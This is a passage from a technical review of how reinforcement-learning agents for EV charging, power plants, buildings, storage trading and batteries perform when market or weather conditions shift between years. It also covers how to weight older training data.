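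*SustainGym* also includes a charging controller that needs no training. It uses model predictive control, which means that at each step it calculates the best currents for the next 15 minutes from the cars present and the emissions forecast, applies the first step of the plan and then recalculates. Across the tasks where such controllers were available, they tended to perform more consistently than most learned agents. The charging controller learns nothing from 2019 data that could become outdated, but it does depend on the information drivers enter. *Out-of-Distribution-Aware Electric Vehicle Charging* (2023), which uses the same Caltech data, documents errors in these entries. It also warns that reinforcement-learning agents trained before the pandemic are likely to perform significantly worse after it. The small benefit of retraining in *SustainGym* doesn't rule this out, because a policy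 can perform much worse in a later period than in its training period even if a retrained policy would do only slightly better.

### Data centre, power plant and building

In the data-centre task, the agent decides every hour what share of the computing capacity the scheduler may use. Jobs that do not fit have to wait, ideally for an hour with cleaner electricity. Emissions lower the agent's reward, as does a penalty for allowing too little capacity over a day for the waiting work. Yeh and colleagues trained the algorithms PPO, SAC and DDPG for 60 one-month episodes, or about 45,000 hourly decisions. The change from 2019 to 2021 had essentially no effect on their performance.

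This result may have a harmless explanation. If emissions fell by the same proportion in every hour, the cleanest hours would remain the cleanest and the best schedule would hardly change. The agent also receives a 24-hour emissions forecast, so a policy that had learned to follow it could find the new clean hours without retraining. But a policy that had learned to ignore emissions would produce the same result. The published comparison includes model predictive control but no random or constant policy, so it does not show how much the agents had learned. Google had released job records only for May 2019, so the jobs were the same in both settings and the shift was narrower than a real change of year. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic test would also change the jobs and the machines.

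The most surprising of the four results comes from the power plant, where agents trained with simulated wind power did worse in the test with wind power than agents trained without it. This was true for both single-agent and multi-agent PPO. The agent controls three gas turbines and a steam turbine, and has to meet demand for electricity and steam. Both settings use 250 days between May 2021 and January 2022, but the shifted setting adds the wind power, which makes the remaining demand for electricity more variable.

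If a retrained agent does worse in the windy setting than the original one, either its training failed to find the best policy for that setting or chance affected the comparison. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the extra variability made learning harder. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Training for longer, or adding the wind gradually, would show whether the retrained agents catch up.

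The size of the penalties offers some support for their explanation. The penalty is 2 for each megawatt by which a turbine's output changes between steps, and 1,000 for each megawatt of unmet demand. Even if all four turbines swung across their full ranges every 15 minutes, the penalties for those changes would total about 84,000 a day, while the published plot of daily returns runs down to −30 million. Fuel costs are also small on that scale, so nearly all the visible differences must come from unmet demand and broken operating limits. The rules that set those limits are the same with and without wind, and an agent may learn to follow them more quickly when demand is steady. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well agents handle frequent changes of output, the difficulty that wind power was supposed to add.

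The result also needs checking because the appendix calls the training data with wind out-of-distribution and the data without wind in-distribution, although the test includes wind. This is probably only a wording error, since the plot and the main text agree with each other. But if the plot's labels were also swapped, the surprising result would disappear.

In the building task, the agent heats and cools the zones of a small office in Tucson, Arizona. It loses reward for using energy and for missing the target temperatures. Yeh and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and A2C agents on June 2004 or January 2003 and tested all of them on January 2003. The agents trained on January did much better, which is unsurprising because an agent trained in a desert summer has little experience of heating. An operator with a full year of records would mostly avoid the problem of a missing season, so the gap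 is a poor guide to the loss between one year and the next. The January agents were also tested on the month they had trained on, which may have increased their lead. Other researchers have used SustainGym's building task to test robust training, which a later section describes.

In the published comparisons, retraining helped a lot only after the change of season. It helped slightly or not at all in the two experiments that move from 2019 to 2021. These results support a weaker claim than the one Yeh made to Caltech's Resnick Sustainability Institute in *Interview Christopher Yeh Caltech Grad Student on Gyms for Sustainability*, where he said that standard algorithms perform worse in environments that have changed over time.

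### Whether multi-agent policies cope better

Yeh and colleagues suspect that multi-agent policies may handle distribution shift better. When several agents learn at once, each faces an environment that keeps changing because the others change their behaviour, and this might prepare them for other kinds of change. As evidence, Yeh and colleagues point out that among agents trained in the original settings, the multi-agent ones did best in the shifted settings, both in charging and the power plant.

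Multi-agent PPO was also the best learned method overall on these two tasks, so its lead after the shift may only reflect better learning. For example, a single agent might get a daily reward of 2.0 after training on old data and 2.1 after retraining, while a multi-agent policy gets 4.0 and 5.0. The multi-agent policy would then get twice the reward after the shift, but it would fall 20% short of its retrained version, compared with about 5% for the single agent. To show that multi-agent training protects against shift, an experiment would have to find a smaller gap for the multi-agent policy, and Yeh and colleagues do not report such a result.

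The results may also be good simply because the control problem divides naturally among the agents. In charging, one shared policy can learn from every station's experience and has to choose only one current at a time. However, the multi-agent format was not enough by itself, since only one of the three multi-agent charging methods clearly beat random actions. The changes agents experience in training also differ from those they meet later. For example, a station's agent may get used to neighbours that charge more or less aggressively without ever seeing drivers arrive at unfamiliar hours.

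### Constructed stress and later years in newer benchmarks

Newer benchmarks differ in whether they use later years at all. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, a suite of five power-system tasks that runs entirely on graphics processors, construct their shifts by altering the test conditions. In one task, an agent runs a transmission network with 54 generators. Standard PPO minimises operating cost, while a variant called PPO-Lagrangian also learns penalties for violating safety limits. Pan and colleagues trained both and then tested them with weaker power lines and with higher demand. The figures show how often lines were overloaded:

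| Test condition | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| No added stress | 36% | 6% |
| Line capacity cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

PPO-Lagrangian was safer than PPO in every condition, but without added stress it cost £3.50 million a day, compared with £1.58 million for PPO. The weaker lines raised the overload rate more for PPO (13 percentage points) than for PPO-Lagrangian (10 points), but the relative increase was larger for PPO-Lagrangian, whose overloads became 2.7 times as frequent, compared with 1.4 times for PPO. The main comparison includes no agents retrained under stress, so it doesn't show how many of the extra overloads were avoidable.

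In another task, where agents bid for power companies in an electricity market, Pan and colleagues raised demand by 10% or cut wind generation by 5%. The ranking of the four bidding strategies stayed the same. This is weak evidence of robustness because the strategies' earnings were already far apart. Before these changes, the learned strategy earned £395,000 a day and its nearest rival earned £303,000. The test also changed only one condition at a time, whereas demand, wind, prices and equipment can all change together in a later year.

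In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) tested agents on later years in three of their six tasks. For a household battery in Italy, they trained PPO on 2015–2019 data and tested it on 2020. PPO earned more than the simple rules, but its results varied widely. The test also used 28 household demand profiles that were not in the training data, so both the year and the households were new. For currency trading, they trained agents on 2019–2020 data, chose the best versions using 2021 data and tested them on 2022. Neither PPO nor DQN consistently beat the two simplest strategies, holding euros all day or betting against them all day. In the selection year, three random seeds produced three clearly different PPO policies.

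The third test by Salaorni and colleagues uses records from Lake Como in northern Italy that begin in 1946. They trained an agent on 52 years of data to control water releases from a dam, then tested it on the next 13 years. The agent had a higher average return than four simple rules, with little variation between years, and was much better at avoiding overflows. Thirteen test years are much stronger evidence than the single summer in SustainGym's charging task, although the published settings list only one training seed. Salaorni and colleagues did not compare the agents in any of their three tasks with agents retrained on the test years, so the performance gap between the two is unknown.

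## Charging stations trained and tested on different price years

Ponse, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) used *Chargax*, a fast simulator of car-charging stations, to train agents on Dutch electricity prices from 2021, 2022 or 2023, and tested each agent on all three years. For each test year, the agents trained on that year can serve as the retrained reference. On 2022 prices, agents trained on 2021 or 2023 earned more than agents trained on 2022.

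### The station, the reward and the agent

The simulated station has 16 charging points, ten with fast direct current and six with slower alternating current. Cars arrive at random, at rates that depend on the time of day, and the agent cannot refuse a car while a point is free. Some drivers leave at a fixed time regardless of charge, while others wait until their cars have the energy they came for. Every five minutes, the agent sets the current at each point in steps of a tenth of the maximum. If the cables and transformers cannot carry the total, the simulator scales the currents down.

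The reward for a step is the station's profit:

reward = 0.75 × E_cars − p × E_grid − c

Here E_cars is the energy delivered to cars, E_grid is the slightly larger amount drawn from the grid, p is the market price and c is a fixed running cost. Chargax can also add penalties, such as one for sending drivers away with too little charge, but these have zero weight by default.

Only the price p changes from year to year, since the cars and drivers come from the same distributions. The test therefore isolates the effect of price better than SustainGym's charging experiment, where driver behaviour and emissions changed together, but it covers fewer of the changes that a real new year brings.

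The fixed sale price of 0.75 per kilowatt-hour, presumably in euros, equals €750 per megawatt-hour, while 95% of the Belgian prices that Klicks and colleagues recorded for 2012–2025 were at or below €206. If Dutch prices were similar, almost every kilowatt-hour sold made money in all three years. The agent's main task in each year would then have been to charge cars before they left, and buying at the cheapest moments would have added a smaller profit.

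The agents learned with PPO, which collects experience with the current policy and then shifts it slightly towards actions that turned out better than expected. The review draft of *Chargax* lists ten million training steps, or about 34,700 simulated days, which take roughly a minute to run on a graphics processor. For each simulated day, the simulator picks one recorded day's prices at random from the training year, so each recorded day comes up about 95 times. In the published version, the year comparison uses ten random seeds and 36,500 test days.

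### Reading the matrix

The experiment has nine combinations of training and test year:

| Trained on | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Same year | One year later; earned more than the 2022 agents | Two years later |
| 2022 | One year earlier | Same year; lowest profit in this column | One year later |
| 2023 | Two years earlier | One year earlier; earned more than the 2022 agents | Same year |

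The table gives no profits because Ponse and colleagues show them only as bars, without values. The axis runs from about 280 to 400 a day instead of starting at zero, so the bars exaggerate the differences. A profit of 340 looks half as high as one of 400 but is only 15% lower. If all nine profits lie within this range, the lowest-earning group of agents in each test year earned at most about 30% less than the highest-earning group.

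The layout matches Holzinger and Colletti's matrix, with each group's own training year on the diagonal. In the 2022 column, the gap to the retrained policy is negative for both groups trained on other years. The drops along each row from a group's result in its own training year are harder to interpret, because higher electricity prices lower profit whatever the agent does. For example, if the average purchase price rose from 0.10 to 0.25 per kilowatt-hour, the margin would fall from 0.65 to 0.50. An agent that behaved as before would lose 23% of its profit before running costs and energy losses.

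Only the three combinations above the diagonal test agents on a later year. The 2023 agents' success on 2022 prices is useful evidence about learning, but no operator could have used those agents in 2022. The 2021 agents' success matters more in practice, since an operator could have trained them before 2022 began. However, the comparison mixes days from all seasons within each year, so it doesn't show when the 2021 agents' advantage arose, or whether an agent retrained every month during 2022 would have done better.

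Three years are also too few to show what made 2022 different. Prices that year were both higher and more volatile, and separating the two effects would require years with only one of these features. Repeating the test over 36,500 days does not help, because a year contains only 365 different days of prices.

### Mismatched years and hard years

An agent can do badly on a test year because it learned from a different kind of year, or because it learned poorly from the year it had. The first problem depends on the pair of years. The second belongs to the training year alone and lowers the agent's profit wherever it is tested. Two invented years, A and B, show how the problems combine:

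| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 400 | 330 |
| Trained on B | 365 | 315 |

In this example a mismatch between training and test year always costs 10, and training on B always costs a further 25 because B is hard to learn from. On B's prices, the agents trained on B avoid the mismatch but still earn 15 less than the agents trained on A. Writing J(A, B) for the profit of agents trained on A and tested on B, the average cost of a mismatch is

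½ × [J(A, A) + J(B, B) − J(A, B) − J(B, A)] = ½ × (400 + 315 − 330 − 365) = 10

Each year's general price level cancels out, and so does the loss from poor training if that loss is the same on both test years. The same calculation would work for any pair of years in Chargax.

The published findings suggest that 2022 prices were hard to learn from. The review draft calls training on them suboptimal "even when evaluating on this same year", which implies that the 2022 agents did poorly on the other years too. The wide profit margin probably also limited the loss from training and testing on different years, since charging cars promptly was a good policy in every year. The windy setting in SustainGym's power-plant task may have been similarly hard to learn from, since training with wind power led to worse results in windy conditions.

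A hard year makes the retrained policy a poor reference. The negative gap in the 2022 column shows that the 2022 agents were further from the best possible result than the 2021 agents, which may themselves have been far from it. Comparing both with a simple rule would help to judge them. Elsewhere in the paper, Ponse and colleagues compare PPO with a rule that always charges as fast as possible, but they do not include this rule in the year comparison. Hard years also complicate training methods that concentrate on the worst-performing period, because the agent may train mostly on a year from which it learns little.

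### Why training on 2022 prices may have failed

As in the power-plant task, either training missed the best policy or chance affected the comparison, though chance is less likely because the comparison used ten seeds. The 2022 agents even had an advantage in the test, because they had apparently trained on the same days of prices. The agent observes which day it is, so they could have memorised when electricity was expensive on a particular date. Ponse and colleagues think the price surges of 2022 probably complicated training, but they report no experiment that tests this.

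Price surges could make training harder, for example by making rewards more volatile. PPO evaluates an action by comparing the rewards that follow it with a second network's prediction. When prices vary more, so do the rewards after the same action, and the agent needs more experience to distinguish a good action from a lucky one. Doubling the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the number of independent samples needed to estimate their mean with the same precision.

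The scale of the rewards may also have mattered. With a fixed sale price, higher electricity prices make the typical reward smaller, while price swings make the rewards more uneven. The draft lists one set of training settings for its experiments, and these may have suited the other two years better. They limit the size of a single update to 100, whereas 0.5 is a common choice, so the limit would have done little to restrain an update caused by an extreme day. Rescaling each year's rewards to the same spread before training would show how much reward scale matters.

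The 2022 agents may have needed more training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, shrinks during training, so an agent that learns slowly may stop improving before it has caught up. This is the easiest explanation to check, because a run ten times as long would take only about eleven minutes. If the 2022 agents still trailed on their own year after that run, more of the same training would not close the gap.

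Even perfect training might not have maximised the profit that the test measured. The discount factor is 0.99 per five-minute step, so a reward eight hours away counts only 38% as much as an immediate one during training. If the station has a battery, storing electricity for eight hours increases the agent's discounted reward only if the later price is more than 2.6 times the earlier one. The test counts profit over the whole day, so a smaller price rise would be profitable if it covered the energy losses. The discounting could therefore make the agents miss profitable trades in any year, and the loss may be larger when prices swing widely.

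### The Indoor-Training Effect

Other researchers have found similar results in simple video games, where they could control the difficulty directly. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared two agents in the same noisy game, one trained in that game and the other in a version without noise. The name refers to a tennis player who practises indoors, away from the wind, before playing outdoors.

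Bono and colleagues built 60 variants of three games: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The variants differ in their layout, in the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle, and in the amount of noise. To add noise, the researchers listed every state of a game and changed the probability p of moving from one state to another:

new probability = (N × p + δ) / (N + sum of all δ)

N is the number of states, and each δ is a random number with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). The change allows moves that the original rules exclude, such as a ghost jumping across the board.

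The agents used Q-learning and SARSA, two older methods that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents. In many variants of all three games, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with noise. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents even a small difference can be significant.

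The noise probably caused only a mild mismatch, but it made learning much harder. It mainly adds jumps to random states, which happen whatever the player does and so hardly change which action is best. But the jumps make each action's outcome less consistent, and 1,000 games may be too few to average this out. Fixed sale prices may have had a similar effect in Chargax, by keeping the best actions much the same from year to year while the rewards became more erratic.

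The effect also appeared when Bono and colleagues changed the behaviour of opponents instead of adding noise. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. The advantage was smaller in a similar test with Pong. The paper's text and figure caption differ on which paddle the agents trained against, so it is unclear whether they moved from an easier game to a harder one.

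Training in the noisy game led to higher scores in some variants. To find out why, Bono and colleagues calculated the share of all state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried during training. This share was larger on average in those variants. Plausibly, an agent needs experience of the situations it will face, and training without noise helps only if it covers most of them.

The rank correlation between this share and the difference in reward was only 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong, so differences in exploration account for roughly 18% and 7% of the variation in ranks. The positive sign is puzzling because the paper defines the difference as the reward of the agent trained without noise minus that of the other agent, which should give a negative correlation. The researchers may have subtracted in the opposite order.

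Bono and colleagues tested only games and caution that their main results may not carry over to agents with neural networks. The Chargax agents do use neural networks and real prices, but the years they were trained and tested on differed in more than noise. European electricity prices began to climb in the second half of 2021, so that year's training data included both cheap and expensive months. This variety may have prepared the agents for 2022 better than a uniformly calm year would have. A closer equivalent to Bono and colleagues' experiments would be to train agents on smoothed 2022 prices and test them on the real ones.

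## Storage trading tested through the 2021–2022 price crisis

In Chargax, the price surge of 2022 probably made training harder. In the pumped-storage study by Klicks and colleagues, the training years are 2007–2009, and the surge falls in the test years, 2012–2025. The dam, reward, network and training procedure stayed the same throughout, and only the market information in the policy's input changed.

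The average price in the test years was 39% higher than in the training years, and the standard deviation was 81% higher. Most of the rise in the average came from 2021 and 2022. Belgian prices averaged €31.90 per MWh in 2020 and €98.20 in 2021, according to S&P Global, and €245 in 2022, according to the grid operator Elia's *Belgium's 2022 electricity mix* (2023). If every year counts equally, the other twelve test years averaged about €54, close to the €50.60 of the training years.

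### The agent and its inputs

Every hour the agent releases water to generate electricity, pumps water back up, or does nothing. It learns with Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action: the reward now plus the discounted rewards that follow. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

target = r + γ × Q_old(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that the current network rates highest in the next state, and Q_old is an earlier copy of the network. Using one copy to choose the action and another to value it reduces the tendency to overestimate. Training lasted 20 episodes. The share of random actions began at 100% and shrank by a twentieth after each episode, so it was still about 38% in the last one.

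For each of five random seeds, Klicks and colleagues kept the version that earned the largest share of the best possible profit in 2010–2011. Prices varied less in those two years than in either of the other periods, so this selection favoured versions that suit a calm market.

The policies always know the water level. Klicks and colleagues combined it with three blocks of market information:

| Block | Contents |
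|---|---|
| Absolute | The current price, the hour, the day of the week and whether it is a weekend |
| Relative | The current price compared with the past day and week, its position in the recent range, its ratio to moving averages, two indicators borrowed from share trading, and the date compared with recent dates |
| Forecast | Predicted prices for the next 24 hours, how unusual they are and how uncertain the prediction is |

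They tested each block alone and in every combination, which gave seven policies with 8 to 48 inputs. The blocks overlap somewhat because the forecasting model itself uses relative prices.

The baseline rule, which needs no neural network, scores the current price against recent prices, then pumps when the score is low and releases when it is high. Because new prices replace old ones in the comparison, the rule adjusts to a new price level without retraining.

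### What a relative price keeps and loses

A common relative price is the z-score, which the relative block includes for the past 24 and 168 hours:

z = (p − m) / s

Here p is the current price, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of recent prices. The table shows how the formula's value changes when five invented prices triple, and when each rises by €100 instead. The last column gives the profit from filling 1 MWh of storage at the lowest price and emptying it at the highest, using the dam's efficiencies of 0.8 and 0.9.

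| Recent prices, € per MWh | m | s | z of the highest price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14.1 | 1.41 | €25.50 |
| 90, 120, 150, 180, 210 | 150 | 42.4 | 1.41 | €76.50 |
| 130, 140, 150, 160, 170 | 150 | 14.1 | 1.41 | −€9.50 |

When all prices triple, m and s triple too, so z does not change. A policy trained on the first row would therefore receive a familiar z-score of 1.41 for the unfamiliar price of €210. The best trade is also the same, so a policy that acts on z alone would still trade well. On the first day of the new prices, however, the window still holds the old ones, and €210 gets a z-score of (210 − 50)/14.1 = 11.3. With a weekly window, the z-scores take a week to return to their usual values.

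In the last row, the z-score is again 1.41, but the trade loses money because the selling price must be at least 39% above the buying price to cover the energy losses. A policy that receives only z-scores cannot distinguish this market from the other two. The ratio of price to average can help because it is 1.4 in the first two rows and 1.13 in the third. However, the ratio becomes very large when the average is near zero and changes sign when the average is negative, and the test years include prices down to −€500.

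### Results in the later years

The figures are percentages of the best possible profit, averaged over the five seeds. The last two columns come from the other European price zones.

| Inputs | 2007–2009 | 2010–2011 | 2012–2025 | Median of 39 zones | Zones where it beat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling rule | 50.9 | 49.7 | 37.4 | 29.2 | – |
| Absolute | 75.3 | 78.9 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
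| Relative | 41.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Forecast | 65.2 | 54.9 | 33.4 | 26.8 | 14.0 |
| Absolute + relative | 86.8 | 81.5 | 49.9 | 39.8 | 36.0 |
| Absolute + forecast | 88.1 | 84.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 32.4 |
| Relative + forecast | 70.5 | 63.5 | 42.1 | 33.3 | 23.8 |
| All three | 89.4 | 85.3 | 55.6 | 47.5 | 38.2 |

Only combinations of input blocks beat the rolling rule in the later years, and all of them did. Adding relative prices to absolute ones raised the result by 21 points in the test years but by less than 3 points in the selection years, 2010–2011. A researcher who looked only at the selection years might have dropped the relative prices because the gain was so small.

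The relative-only policy was already poor before the market changed. It captured less profit than the rolling rule on its own training data, although its inputs included a rolling price score like the one the rule uses. A network with those inputs could presumably have imitated the rule, so the policy failed partly because it didn't learn to use them well. The value of an action may have been harder to estimate because the same relative inputs preceded very different rewards, as in the table of invented prices. This difficulty and the missing information about the size of the opportunity would both explain why the policy improved with absolute prices.

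The rule also helps show how difficult the later years were. It had no learned parameters to go out of date, yet its share of the best possible profit fell by a quarter between the selection and test years. The share fell by 63% for the absolute policy and by 35% for the policy with all three input blocks. The later market was therefore probably harder to trade without advance knowledge, but the absolute policy lost far more than this would explain. The policy with all three input blocks still earned the most, although its lead over the rule shrank from 36 percentage points to 18.

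Klicks and colleagues trained no policies on later prices, so it is unknown how much of the loss retraining would recover. They also do not report the crisis years separately, so the crisis's contribution to the absolute policy's overall result of 28.8% cannot be determined. If 2021 and 2022 offered half of all the profit available in the test period and the policy earned nothing in them, it would have captured about 58% in the other twelve years. But the overall result would be the same if the policy did equally badly in every year, in which case the crisis would have little to do with its failure.

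Simple controllers can be even harder to beat when prices follow a timetable. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026), a planner with a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent conditions will continue, achieved 99.2% of the savings possible with perfect foresight. An agent trained with SAC raised the site's electricity costs above what they would have been without a battery. A comparison of learned policies alone would have missed the planner's advantage. Because the tariffs were fixed, the experiment compares learning with planning but does not test the effect of a change of year.

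### Belgium and the other European zones

The Belgian test uses prices from the same place as the training data but from different years. In the test on the 39 other zones, the place differs and, in most cases, so do the years, because Klicks and colleagues used the longest unbroken price series for each zone, usually about eleven years, from a data platform that opened only in 2015. Measuring the effect of place alone would require foreign prices from 2007–2011, or Belgian results for the same years as each foreign series.

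The policy with all three blocks captured 55.6% in Belgium, 53.9% in the Netherlands, 50.8% in France and 50.4% in Germany. On this rough comparison, moving the policy to a neighbouring country seems to have reduced its performance little beyond the loss from testing on later years. Cross-border trade links prices in these countries. Such links also mean that the 39 zones are not independent tests. For example, the policy scored 55.9% in both Latvia and Lithuania.

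Adding relative inputs to absolute prices raised the median by 34 points across zones, compared with 21 points in later Belgian years. The absolute policy beat the rolling rule only in Corsica, where the rule lost money. This would be expected if zones differ in their usual price level, since absolute inputs tie that level to Belgium before 2010. The rule beat the policy with all three blocks only in Romania, by 45.1% to 43.3%.

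The remedy largely failed in seven zones in Norway and northern Sweden. The policy with all inputs scored between −18.9% and 16.3% there, and the rolling rule lost money in all seven. An idle dam would have scored zero. Klicks and colleagues point out that prices in these zones vary little within a day. When s is small, a trivial price movement produces a large z-score. If prices stay between €40 and €41, the day's highest price may look like an excellent time to sell, but no trade can cover the energy losses.

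### Which changes relative inputs can handle

The Nordic results involve a different place, but a narrow price range can also arrive with time. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, trained a PPO agent on New York prices from 2018–2019 and tested it from April to early June 2020, during the pandemic. The average price spread over 24 hours had fallen to 27.8% of its training value. Their accounts charge $10 of wear for every megawatt-hour that passes through the battery. These are the profits over two weeks:

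| Controller | February–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle battery | $0 | $0 |
| Rule based on the past seven days | −$245 | −$259 |
| Planner that ignores wear | −$400 | −$686 |
| Planner that counts wear | $37 | $23 |
| PPO | $31 | $18 |

The rule sold when the price was two standard deviations above its weekly average and bought when it was half a standard deviation below. In the later period, its trades earned roughly $76 before wear, but they moved 33 MWh, which caused $335 of wear. The rule also lost money before April, so the narrower spread was not the only cause of its losses. PPO moved only 2 MWh in two weeks. It succeeded mostly by leaving the battery idle, which a rule that considers only whether a price is unusual cannot learn to do. The $5 difference between PPO and the better planner is smaller than the variation between PPO's five seeds.

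Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) examined the same remedy for forecasting in more detail in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*. The method subtracts the mean of each input window and divides by its standard deviation before forecasting, then converts the forecast back to the original units. For day-ahead forecasts of electricity consumption, tested on new customers and dates, the mean squared error was 0.59, compared with 23.55 when all data were scaled by one fixed mean and standard deviation. On road traffic, whose level was already stable, the method raised the error from 6.51 to 7.27. The researchers conclude that it removes differences in level and scale but can discard useful context, and that it does not correct for changes in how future values depend on past ones.

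These forecasters restore the level and scale of prices at the end, but a trading policy cannot, because its output is a decision to pump or release water rather than a price. The policy has to get information about the size of price swings some other way, which may be why absolute and relative inputs worked so much better together. Past prices can also be used in the reward. *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares two reward functions on New England prices from 2016, and only the one that takes past prices into account led to a profit. That profit was measured during training, so it is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in later years.

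The daily pattern of prices has changed too. According to the French grid operator RTE, the midday plateau between the morning and evening peaks has become a trough as solar generation has grown and midday consumption has fallen. The average gap between the highest and lowest price of the day rose from €27.2 in 2019 to €89.7 in 2025, or from 69% to 147% of the average price. *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026), a report by the EU energy regulators' agency ACER, finds cheaper middays and sharper price contrasts across Europe. In such a market, a dam can often sell in the morning, refill at noon and sell again in the evening. A policy can detect from a relative price that noon is cheap, but not that another peak will follow, and one trained on 2007–2009 may have learned to refill only at night.

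Forecast inputs could supply the missing information if the forecasting model still fits the market. In the New York study, replacing seasonal forecasts with persistence forecasts cut weekly profit from about $18 to $9 for PPO and from $23 to $17 for the planner that accounts for wear. Adding forecasts to absolute and relative inputs raised the Belgian test result by about 6 points, so forecasts were still useful after 2011, but this does not show how well they worked under the new daily pattern.

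The Belgian test combines the higher price level, the wider swings, the midday trough and any new link between past and future prices, so it shows that relative inputs help overall but not which of these changes they help with. The zones with small daily swings are stronger evidence about one weakness, although they also differ from Belgium in other ways. Altered copies of the 2010–2011 prices would separate the effects. Tripling every price would test the level and scale, adding €100 would test whether the policy avoids trading on unprofitable swings, and lowering only the midday prices would test the daily pattern. If a policy failed only the last of these tests, rescaling its inputs further would not help, and it would need training data that includes the midday trough. Klicks and colleagues likewise suggest training on more recent years as the next step for an operator who wants the highest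 profit.

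## Choosing the mix of past periods to train on

An operator who trains on more recent years, as Klicks and colleagues suggest, still has to decide what to do with the old ones. Dropping them shrinks an archive that may already be small. Keeping them teaches the policy about a market that may no longer exist. The training mixture expresses this decision as a set of weights. If J(π, k) is the average return of policy π on data from k years before the test year, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

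β₁J(π, 1) + β₂J(π, 2) + … + β_K J(π, K)

where the weights β add up to 1. In a simulator, the simplest way to apply the weights is to draw episodes from each year with the matching probability. The weights can also apply to kinds of episode, such as weeks with and without a power cut.

Years with equal weights can still influence the policy unequally. If all prices in one year are three times as high as in another, the same trades earn three times as much, so the higher-priced year counts three times as much in the summed returns. Dividing each year's returns by the profit available in that year would correct this.

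### Sample size and staleness

Using more years averages out chance, but the added years are older and less relevant. Suppose a trading policy has to learn the typical gap between the day's lowest and highest price. The gap grows by €2 a year, and chance moves each year's average away from this trend with a standard deviation of €10. If the policy learns the weighted average of past gaps, its mean squared error in the test year is

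(2 × average age)² + 100 / effective years

The average age is the weighted average of k. The effective number of years is 1/Σβₖ², which equals the actual number of years when the weights are equal.

| Mixture | Weights in %, newest year first | Average age | Effective years | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year only | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 104 |
| Latest three years | 33, 33, 33, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 49 |
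| Equal pooling | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 56 |
| Halving every year | 52, 26, 13, 6, 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 49 |
| Falling in equal steps | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 46 |

Training on the latest year alone gives the worst result because a single year of data is so noisy. With slower drift, older data would stay useful for longer. If the gap grew by only €0.50 a year, the best equally weighted window would be nine years.

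*Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025), a mathematical study of robust optimisation with changing data, compares the same families of weights. It finds that, for steady drift, a window of s periods performs as well as exponentially declining weights with a decay rate of 2/(s + 1). A three-year window therefore matches weights that halve every year indefinitely. Weights that fall in equal steps, when properly tuned, do at least as well as either across a range of drift patterns, including steady drift.

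For a policy trained by replaying past data, the sample size is the number of different recorded days, however often training repeats them.

Data from old crises may be irrelevant for years and then become relevant again. *From Intraday Orderbook to Imbalance Price* (2026) compares models that forecast imbalance prices, which market participants pay when their deliveries differ from their schedules. The models were trained on the latest month, the latest six months, everything after 2022, or all available data. In both Germany and Austria, a model trained on all the data performed best overall. According to the paper, the right choice depends on whether future conditions will resemble the 2022 crisis.

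Removing a crisis year from training also shrinks the dataset, so a change in performance could come from losing the crisis or from having less data. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) separates these effects with a placebo, comparing the deletion of 2020 from a five-year training window with the deletion of the same amount of data at random. The same control would suit experiments that leave 2022 out of a policy's training.

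### Optimal weights for random drift

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive the best weights for a different kind of drift. They assume that the modeller has already dealt with predictable changes, such as seasons and trends, and that the remaining changes are random. Their model divides possible observations into many small groups. In each period, a separate random factor W, with an average of 1, multiplies each group's probability. For example, cold, windless evenings might be 30% more common than usual one year and 10% less common the next. The factors are independent across groups, but a group's factor can persist from period to period. The correlation between its values in two periods depends only on how far apart the periods are.

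Under these assumptions, the expected extra loss in the next period is proportional to

E[(W_next − Σβₖ Wₖ)²] + r Σβₖ²

The first term measures how poorly the weighted past matches the next period. The second measures sampling noise, and r is large when each period has few observations. The table gives the sum for three mixtures of five years, assuming that the factors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring years, 0.64 between years two apart, and so on:

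| Mixture | Plentiful data (r = 0.05) | Moderate data (r = 0.5) | Scarce data (r = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year only | 0.45 | 0.90 | 3.40 |
| Halving every year | 0.46 | 0.62 | 1.51 |
| Equal pooling | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Each of the three mixtures is the best in one column. Jeong and colleagues derive all three practices as special cases of their optimum. When sampling noise dominates, it is best to pool all observations equally. When drift dominates and the correlation decays as in this example, the latest period gets a weight equal to the correlation between neighbouring periods, and the remaining weight is spread evenly over the whole past. If each period's factor also contains short-lived noise, the best weights decline exponentially with age.

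They offer two ways to estimate the weights. The first is to blend the three practices, choosing the proportions by cross-validation. The second is to find the weights that would have best predicted the next period's averages of chosen statistics from their past averages.

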